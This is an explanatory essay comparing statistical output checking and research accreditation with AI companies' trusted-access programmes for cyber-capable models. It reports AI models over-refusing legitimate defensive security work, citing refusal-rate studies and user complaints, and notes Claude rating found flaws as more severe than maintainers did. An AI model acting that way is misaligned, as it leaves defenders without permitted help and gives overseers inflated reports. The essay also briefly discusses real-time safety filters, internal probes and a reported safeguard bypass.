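SACRO moves part of the check to when the researcher produces the result. The researcher types a familiar command in a statistics program, and SACRO's version of it creates the usual table and a report on the table's risks. An economist who sees at once that a cell covers only four firms can merge it with another before asking for release. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022) call the checking semi-automated because the toolkit supports human checkers and leaves the decision to them.

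Trained machine-learning models are much harder to check than tables. A model can memorise some of the records it learned from, and a checker can't find them by reading its millions of parameters. The project's technical report, also called *SACRO*, warns that research environments lack the resources or skills to assess this risk. The ONS keeps outputs inside its Secure Research Service when it can't tell whether they are safe, so it bars researchers from exporting model files. They may use machine learning only to produce static results such as tables, charts, reports or code.

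### A patch, a report and an exploit

The total turnover of 12 firms is useful because the economist doesn't care about any particular firm. A software maker could likewise safely tell its investors that testers found 40 flaws in a product last year, but its programmers can't repair anything with that number. They need to know which line of code is wrong and what happens when it runs, and an attacker needs the same information.

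Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic, the model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates and so run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Work on a flaw like this can produce a patch, a report and a working exploit.

| Output | Who needs it | What it gives an attacker | Whether a checker can make it safe and still useful |
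|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The maintainers, then everyone who runs the software | The location of the flaw, to use against people who haven't updated | Only slightly, because the corrected code has to stay |
| Written report | The maintainers, and later other defenders | The location, the cause and often the way to trigger it | No for the maintainers, but a vague public summary may be fairly safe |
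| Working exploit | People who confirm the flaw or test the repair, and penetration testers | A ready-made attack | Sometimes, if a demonstration that crashes the program is enough |

A checker could delete a patch comment that explains the flaw, or hold back a test that triggers it. But the changed lines still show where to look, and Mythos Preview has turned public fixes into working browser exploits within hours. The danger falls as people install the patch, so how quickly they update matters more than what the checker removes.

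Sensitive details are harder to remove from a vulnerability report. If the wolfSSL report said only that something was wrong with how the library checks certificates, the maintainers would have to find the flaw again. Even that vague description might help an attacker, since AI agents have already found a flaw from a rough description. A checker who applied the statistical test would reject almost every good report, because a good report lets a stranger reproduce the flaw.

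Running an exploit can be enough to cause harm. Researchers often make their exploits do something harmless, such as opening the calculator. This prevents accidents, but a competent attacker can replace the harmless action with a harmful one. A demonstration that only causes a crash reveals less, because turning a crash into control of a computer can take a lot of skill. That may be enough for maintainers who only want to confirm a bug, but a penetration tester who has to show a bank how far an intruder could get needs the full exploit.

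Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its generally available models. It blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports or patches, but it doesn't try to block all searches for flaws, which defenders depend on.

### Customers who see only finished work

One of Anthropic's rules closely resembles output checking. When a testing firm runs a managed service, its customers receive only finished deliverables that the firm's staff have reviewed. The customers may not prompt the model or see its raw output, and Anthropic requires the name of a company officer who signs off. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

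Anthropic explained in August that it considers direct access the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harm. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so.

Some products use the same approach without a human operator. Claude Security, for instance, uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code. It returns each flaw with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. The customer gets no other access to Mythos through the scan.

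This protects well against a customer who wants ransomware, since the product has no function for producing it, but less well against one who wants to learn about flaws. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but a copy of an open-source library looks the same in anybody's repository. Unless Anthropic can tell who is responsible for the code, a criminal who managed to scan such a library could receive a list of flaws that also exist in thousands of other products.

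A managed service has a different weakness, because its reviewers work for the testing firm that the customer is paying and may want to hand over their most impressive result. By contrast, a checker at the ONS works for the office that must protect the data, and gains nothing from releasing a risky table. The published rule also doesn't list what a deliverable may contain, so a finished report could apparently include a working exploit. A client that hired the firm to attack its own website might reasonably want one. Anthropic could strengthen the review by requiring the firm to justify any working exploit for software that other organisations also use.

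### Filters that block honest work

For most users of a trusted-access programme, automated filters rather than human reviewers check the model's outputs, often while the model is still writing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was introducing "probes" that monitor Claude's internal activity as it generates a response. Anthropic acknowledged that blocking suspicious work in real time would cause friction for legitimate researchers.

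Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules for Claude Fable 5, a generally available model of the same class as Mythos. The model's filters sort security work into four categories. They are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as exploit development, and to allow benign work, such as reading logs. They also deliberately block a large part of the remaining category, "low-risk dual use", which includes scanning public systems. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, meaning that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

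A wider margin can block many more honest requests, because they far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the honest ones will stop 95 malicious requests and 1,998 honest ones. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99% and 5%, the filter will stop 4 more malicious requests and 2,997 more honest ones. That might still be worthwhile if each of the 4 would have led to a serious attack.

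*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden systems against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to analyse logs.

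Stating that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. The two groups might have differed in other ways, so Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation and tried the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned that criminals often pretend to have permission.

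The three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current products. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers as refusals, which raises the totals. But the problem has clearly continued. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge of wrongly blocked requests in 2026. At launch, Fable 5's filters passed blocked requests to an older model. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions, but that one security researcher found it affected ordinary incident response and basic forensics. An average over all sessions doesn't show much about how often security teams are blocked, because the filters target their kind of work.

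Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Kelly quotes the company's estimate that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session than with Fable 5. The post also gives a rough measure of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while the same model with trusted-access safeguards scored 60.9%. At about the same time, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might pause or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security.

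*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing refusals block defenders and miss disguised malicious requests. It proposes judging each request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users need it and how technically complex it is. This would avoid relying on claims of authorisation, which anyone can make, but it still couldn't distinguish a penetration tester from a thief who asks for the same tool.

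A principles-based output check lets researchers contest a decision, which the filters do not. An economist whose table fails the threshold can explain why it is safe, and a person will consider the explanation. A security worker whose request is blocked can try different wording, but an attacker would do the same. The access tiers give approved users a standing exception for whole kinds of work. AI companies could also let verified users send individual blocked requests to a human reviewer. That would be too slow for an incident responder, but reasonable for a researcher who can wait until the next day.

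### Choosing who learns of a flaw, and when

Coordinated disclosure accepts that a useful report is dangerous. The content stays intact, and the protection comes from limiting who receives it and when.

Temporary secrecy works better for software flaws than for confidential records, which can stay sensitive for decades. A flaw report loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the patch, so a short period of secrecy can prevent most of the harm.

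Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter deadlines for reports the company sends from 1 January 2027 than the 90 days it allows until then.

| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | Share details publicly after 30 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
| Any other flaw | Share details publicly after 45 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
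| Maintainers are making progress near the deadline | Allow 14 more days on request |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Expect a patch or workaround within 7 days, with 7 more on request |
| Maintainers don't reply within 15 days | Refer the flaw to an outside coordinator and keep to the deadline |
| Patch released | Usually wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details |

The 30-day wait after a patch gives users time to update, but many will need longer, since the median time in Verizon's figures is 43 days.

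Deadlines also put pressure on maintainers who might otherwise ignore a report for years. But if the deadline passes, the finder may have to publish a flaw that nobody has fixed. A statistical agency would never release a confidential table because a deadline had passed. Publishing an unfixed flaw can be justified, because other people may find the same flaw, and users who know about it can at least switch off the affected feature.

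Coordinated disclosure is therefore the better counterpart to output checking for reports and patches, but it works only if the finder cooperates. A criminal with an approved account will not report the flaw to the maintainers, and no disclosure deadline applies to an exploit kept secret. Output checking also assumes honesty, but the security researcher, unlike the economist, already has the result. An AI company still needs to filter the outputs it wouldn't trust people to handle properly.

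### Project Glasswing's backlog

Disclosure also depends on maintainers having time to read the reports. Alongside the work of its Glasswing partners, Anthropic has used Claude to search open-source software for flaws, and it publishes running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026) recorded the number of reports and patches on 22 May, when the dashboard was new. Anthropic last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

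| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, reports grew by about 149 a week and patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some fixes go unnoticed, maintainers will decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing, and the 3,225 reports sent without an independent check may include false alarms.

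Checking is a bottleneck too. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. A statistical checker can clear most tables quickly because they belong to familiar types, but the firms have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because of limited capacity. Until someone reports these flaws, the records of them are worth stealing, as are a testing firm's retained logs.

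The 90-day deadline is already hard to keep. Anthropic had made 1,596 reports by 22 May, and the deadline for all of them had passed by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, 967 would have no known fix. Some of these were probably duplicates, which Anthropic removed from its totals in November. For the rest, the company has to choose between publishing unfixed flaws and withholding them for longer than its policy intends.

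In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That is well within the new 30-day deadline, but the average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had fixed, which at that point were 75 of 530. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked the company to slow down. In its policy, the company now promises to agree a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports. This reduces the burden on maintainers, but it leaves more flaws unreported and gives other people more time to find them.

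Outsiders have found it hard to judge the results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. About three months later, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the totals on Anthropic's dashboard with its public ledger of findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% of the same group that way. In 18 cases, the maintainers had already fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but these comparisons use Anthropic's own records.

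The ledger solves part of the problem Schneier raised. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from the full details of a finding. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the entry. The hash is the nearest thing in security to a safe statistic, because it shows that a record exists without revealing its contents. It can't show that the flaw is real or serious, so outsiders have to take that on trust until publication.

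Organisations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, mostly in their own code and with a less capable model. An organisation that repairs its own software doesn't have to send a dangerous report to anyone else, which removes much of the output problem. A trusted-access programme could therefore give priority to applicants who maintain the code they want to examine.

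Volunteer open-source maintainers would need help to work at that speed. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source projects find and fix flaws. The credits can pay for a model to write more patches, but a maintainer still has to read each one before accepting it.

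## Who accredits, under what law, and how a refusal is challenged

An open-source maintainer who wants a Mythos model to help with a backlog of flaws needs Anthropic's approval. If Anthropic says no, the maintainer can apply again after seven days, but the company doesn't promise to explain its decision or let anyone else review it. An economist who applies for wage records in the UK has more protection, because an Act of Parliament limits what the accrediting body can do.

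### Accreditation under an Act of Parliament

Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority must publish its conditions for accreditation and its grounds for withdrawing it. It must first consult the Information Commissioner, the tax authority, the devolved governments and others. Parliament set two of the conditions itself: research must be in the public interest, and anyone who processes the data must be "a fit and proper person".

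The authority must also issue a code of practice. Both Houses of Parliament approved the first version in July 2018, as the law required, and either House can block a revised version within 40 days. These rules make it hard to change the scheme quietly. For example, an official who wanted to exclude researchers for embarrassing a minister would have to put that rule in writing and consult other public bodies.

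The Act also creates criminal offences. Someone who receives personal information for research and discloses it unlawfully can go to prison for up to two years if they knew the disclosure was unlawful or were reckless about it. The rule for tax records is stricter because prosecutors don't have to prove knowledge or recklessness. The accused must instead show that they reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful or the information was already public.

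The main offence also covers people who receive the information indirectly. If a student in the UK borrowed a colleague's login, as happened at Xiangya Hospital, and passed on records that could identify someone, the student could probably be prosecuted. But a contract with an AI company binds only the people who accepted it. Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries, but lending someone an approved account may only breach the company's terms.

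### The panel and its appeals

The Research Accreditation Panel oversees the UK Statistics Authority's decisions. Its chair is independent, and at least six members must be senior researchers from outside the authority. At least three others represent the public bodies that supply data. Members must declare outside interests and, where appropriate, stay out of decisions that affect those interests. Under terms of reference that the authority published in June 2026, the panel's minutes and the lists of accredited researchers, projects and environments are public, and summaries of rejected applications are to be published with the reasons.

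Applicants can appeal a refusal only on procedural grounds. An economist whose study of exporters' wages is refused for having too little public benefit can't appeal just because they disagree with the panel. They could appeal if the panel hadn't followed its own process, for instance by letting a member with a conflict of interest decide the case.

An applicant has 28 working days to appeal a refusal. The appeals panel must meet within 15 working days of that deadline and announce the result within 15 working days of deciding. Even if the panel decides at its first meeting, the applicant may wait nearly 12 weeks from the refusal. The panel includes the chair of the panel that refused the application, or the chair's delegate, as well as another independent member and the chair of an ethics committee. The appeals panel's decision is final within the scheme, though a court could presumably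 still review whether a public body had acted lawfully.

The criteria the UK Statistics Authority proposed in 2026 would keep the right of appeal and let people apply again after a refusal. They list ten grounds for suspending or withdrawing a researcher's accreditation. Most are specific, such as lying on the application or negligently letting a non-accredited person see identifiable data. One, bringing the scheme into disrepute, is vague enough to leave the authority plenty of discretion.

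The scheme's independence is also limited. The ONS is the authority's executive office, and it runs the Secure Research Service, one of the environments that the authority accredits. If another organisation appeals against a refusal to accredit its environment, the ONS's Chief Security Officer joins the appeals panel. The officer brings useful expertise but works for an organisation that runs a similar service.

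The appeal doesn't cover refusals by the body that owns the data, which can turn down a project that the panel would accept. In a blog post about the Five Safes, Humpherson, the director general of the UK's statistics regulator, passed on one expert's suggestion that data owners should publish their "hard-line restrictions". An economist who knew that the tax authority would never release certain records could design the study without them.

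### Australia's accredited organisations without data

Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 shows how much a data owner's power to refuse can matter. The Act has many of the UK scheme's safeguards, including statutory accreditation, oversight by a National Data Commissioner, and public registers. But the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), conducted by independent reviewer Stephen King, found that the Act had not achieved its objectives.

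By 30 September 2025, 40 organisations were accredited, and accredited organisations had made 37 requests for data through the commissioner's online system. Only eight data-sharing agreements existed under the Act, all between federal bodies for a single project that linked records on disability. No other request had succeeded. The agencies on that project told the review that they would stop using the Act because it was too difficult. A 2024 survey of 19 agencies found more than 11,000 data-sharing agreements outside the Act, some of which may predate it.

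King gives two main reasons for the low take-up. The Act is complicated, with almost 70 requirements for a data-sharing agreement, and agencies don't have to use it. An agency may refuse a request for any reason. It must give the reason in writing within 28 days, but nobody can review the decision. If several agencies hold parts of a dataset, each has a veto.

Agencies also have little to gain by agreeing to share records. They pay for the work and take the blame if something goes wrong, while the benefits go to researchers and the public. Some agencies insisted on their own security assessments of organisations that the commissioner had already checked. Accreditation helped some organisations improve how they managed data, but it rarely led to them receiving data.

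King recommends that agencies share data by default and refuse only on limited grounds that someone else can review. The Act will expire on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament extends it, and King would let it expire unless this change is made and the law is simplified. The government is considering its response, according to the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act*.

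An outside accreditor for AI models could fail in the same way. It might spend months checking a testing firm that every AI company then turns down.

### Access by contract

Anthropic and OpenAI don't have Australia's problem, because each company both checks applicants and owns the model, so approval normally leads to access. But each company also writes the rules, applies them and decides whether it made a mistake.

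OpenAI may take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services or its business. Anthropic also claims sole discretion, but in narrower terms, to restrict or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. The difference may be small in practice, since Anthropic decides what counts as a violation.

| Safeguard | UK research scheme | Anthropic | OpenAI |
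|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Parliament | Contract | Contract |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Published list | Activity that violates company policies | Whatever OpenAI thinks necessary to protect its services or business |
| After a refusal | Appeal on procedure, or a new application | New application after seven days | Another attempt at verification, if the system offers one |
| Public register of approved users | Yes, with rare exceptions | Apparently none | Apparently none |
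| Published information on refusals | Summaries with reasons | Apparently none | Apparently none |

Neither company appears to offer an appeal to people refused admission to its programme. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* invites users to appeal if the company has suspended or closed their account. A banned user therefore seems to have a clearer way to object than a penetration tester whom Anthropic has refused Red Team Access.

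OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. In a thread on the company's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant quoted a support reply that the process "does not support retries or appeals". The current policy does let some applicants try again. Approved users can also contact support if the model blocks a clearly defensive request, though OpenAI doesn't promise to unblock it.

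People can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI found a technical mistake in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised and accepted fault, but the users had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of success. An appeal process might have let those who clearly met the requirements keep working while OpenAI rechecked them.

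Most refused applicants may well be honest, even if the checks are fairly accurate. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. If the checks catch 80 of the 100 and wrongly refuse 3% of the honest applicants, the company refuses 377 people, of whom 297, almost four in five, are honest. Published refusal figures wouldn't reveal which refused applicants were honest, but they could show whether, for instance, the company refused volunteers far more often than employees of large firms.

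A public register of approved users is harder to recommend, because criminals would learn from it whose accounts to steal. Publishing the number of users in each tier, by country and type of employer, would be safer.

### Grounds for refusal

An October version of Anthropic's programme page listed five factors that affect eligibility. Some are easier for an applicant to change than others.

| Factor | What Anthropic considers | What a refused applicant could change |
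|---|---|---|
| The work | Whether the main business fits the programme's defensive purpose | Little, without changing the business |
| Verification | Whether it can confirm who the organisation is and what it does | The evidence |
| Environment | Local law, and the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels access | Little, without moving to another country |
| End customers | Whether the work mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers | The choice of customers |
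| Tier | Whether the applicant meets the requirements for that level | The tier, or any missing security controls |

The right to reapply after seven days helps an organisation that sent the wrong document, but it does little for a testing firm in a country whose government could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic may be right to worry about that firm even if it is entirely honest. But Anthropic doesn't publish how much weight it gives each factor or which countries concern it, so the firm can't tell whether reapplying is worth the effort.

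Anthropic doesn't specify whether the US officials who help review applications for Specialized Access can veto them or only advise. Their involvement makes sense, because intelligence agencies may know that an apparently respectable applicant works for a hostile state. It is more awkward for other countries, because a European company that wanted to test its national grid would need approval through a process in which a foreign government takes part.

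Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and elsewhere. Glasswing members don't need a new review for the current models, so early selection still gives them an advantage over organisations that do similar work.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5's launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order followed a disagreement over a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London security think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying.

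Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For 19 days, no customer had access, however carefully Anthropic had checked them. An American bank with strong security controls lost access, as did any team using the models during an incident.

If Anthropic had recorded every user's nationality, it could perhaps have kept the models running for US citizens. But a company applying as a business doesn't have to send a passport for each employee, and a driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. Collecting nationality would also make it easier for a government to exclude foreigners next time.

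Accreditation combines a judgement about a person or organisation with permission to use something. The directive removed the permission, but the judgement was no less accurate on 13 June than the day before. If other suppliers had accepted the same credential, a bank could have moved to an OpenAI model that weekend without proving its identity and security controls again. This would not have helped if the government had sent the same order to every US company. A foreign hospital would then have needed an open-weight model or a supplier in another country.

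Statutory schemes can stop suddenly too. If new threats emerge, the UK's proposed criteria would let the authority suspend and reassess the organisations that process data, which could halt the work of every researcher who relies on them. But the authority would give notice first. Australia's Act has had an expiry date since Parliament passed it in 2022, so its users have had five years to prepare, while Anthropic's customers had no comparable warning.

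An AI company must obey a lawful order, but it can promise to tell customers quickly, help them move their work, and challenge any order it considers unlawful. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will challenge such orders. But a court case could take months, so a security team should plan for the possibility of losing access to any one restricted model overnight.

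### How much discretion is justified

RUSI accepts there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, such as vetting experts and controlling where they work. It objects mainly to the lack of accountability, and asks who sets the tiers, what criteria they publish, and what people can do when refused.

By October, Anthropic had answered part of this criticism by publishing detailed requirements for each tier. But a firm can meet them all and still be refused, and it would then have no better recourse than it had in June.

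RUSI is also concerned about a US executive order that provides for the government to see some models before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, whereas the European Union's AI Office takes its power to evaluate models from published articles of the AI Act. This part of the criticism is about governments testing models, but it also applies to defenders using them, because people can't effectively challenge a decision if they aren't allowed to know the rule behind it.

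The companies have a good reason to keep some of their screening secret. If Anthropic told an impostor that a fake employer's website had looked too new, the impostor would use an older one next time. OpenAI's refusal to describe its checks is sensible for the same reason. But secrecy doesn't rule out an appeal. A reviewer who took no part in the original decision could read the whole file and tell the applicant only the result. Similarly, UK courts handling secret intelligence use security-cleared lawyers who can see evidence that the person they represent can't.

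Repeated applications may help an impostor more than an appeal would. With a two-day review and a seven-day wait, an impostor could apply about 40 times a year. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. Anthropic presumably looks at earlier refusals, which should make the real figure much lower. An appeal would give the impostor only one more chance, before a reviewer who already had reason to be suspicious.

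The need for speed is a stronger argument for giving the company discretion over withdrawal. If a tester's account starts attacking a hospital, the company has to shut it off at once, and even a one-day hearing beforehand would take too long. The proposed UK criteria separate suspension from withdrawal, which suits this situation. A company could suspend an account immediately, then hear the tester's side and, within a fixed number of days, either restore access or give a reason for ending it.

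The companies also know things that an outside reviewer doesn't. Anthropic can see when several accounts send similar requests, and may recognise a criminal group from an earlier attack. Governments may have intelligence they won't share even with the company. This justifies letting both object to an applicant, but their objections should still be open to checking, because intelligence can be wrong and two people can have the same name.

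### A company, a government or an independent body

An AI company, a government or an independent organisation could each act as the accreditor, and none of them is best at everything.

| | AI company | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Earns money from the customers it admits | May favour its own citizens and agencies | Strongest, if no single company or government controls its funding |
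| Information | Sees how people use its own models | Has intelligence on criminals and hostile states | Depends on what others share |
| Speed | Can admit people in days and cut them off at once | Can stop access overnight, but detailed reviews may be slow | Probably days or weeks, unless it has staff on call |
| Liability | Can pass some costs to customers by contract | Often hard to sue over a bad decision | Needs insurance and may become overcautious |

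A company's financial interest could make it lenient with a large customer and reluctant to spend an hour checking a volunteer on the cheapest plan.

Governments already do some accreditation. The US review for Specialized Access is one example, and OpenAI's terms for government work limit that work to approved government missions and environments and to protected infrastructure that a government has validated. A government could go further and create a formal licence, with published criteria, appeals and criminal penalties like those in the UK data scheme. Lawfare calls the current US arrangement a de facto licensing system, but the June directive came with few of the protections people expect from a licence. A national licence would leave foreign defenders dependent on another country's politics.

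An independent body could more easily treat a volunteer and a bank alike, and could serve several AI companies at once. Part of the structure already exists, since Anthropic accepts accreditation from outside bodies such as CREST as evidence that a firm does real security work. But an independent body might refuse too many people. Suppose it charged £200 for an application and expected to pay £1 million if someone it approved caused serious harm. It would lose money on average by approving anyone with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing such harm, even if that person's work was worth far more than £200 to the public. King found the same imbalance among Australian agencies. A legal limit on the body's liability for decisions made in good faith would reduce this imbalance.

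Dividing the work is probably the best arrangement. An independent body could verify people and institutions, keep a confidential register, and hear appeals. The AI company would still decide what its model may do in each tier, and could suspend an account at once. The government would warn both about specific threats and take part in reviews for the most dangerous tier.

Australia's experience suggests that the company should also accept accredited people by default and refuse them only on published grounds. If it could still reject them for any reason, the independent body's approval would be worth little. The company should give that body its full reasons for a refusal, even when it can't give them to the applicant. An appeal could then consider whether the decision was right, which the UK procedure does not allow.

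Unless a law required it, the companies would have to agree to this voluntarily, and they would give up some control over products the public will blame them for. But RUSI argues that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with governments alone, which makes it easier to pressure. A shared accreditor with published rules couldn't have blocked the June directive, but could have given officials a narrower option than cutting off every foreign national.
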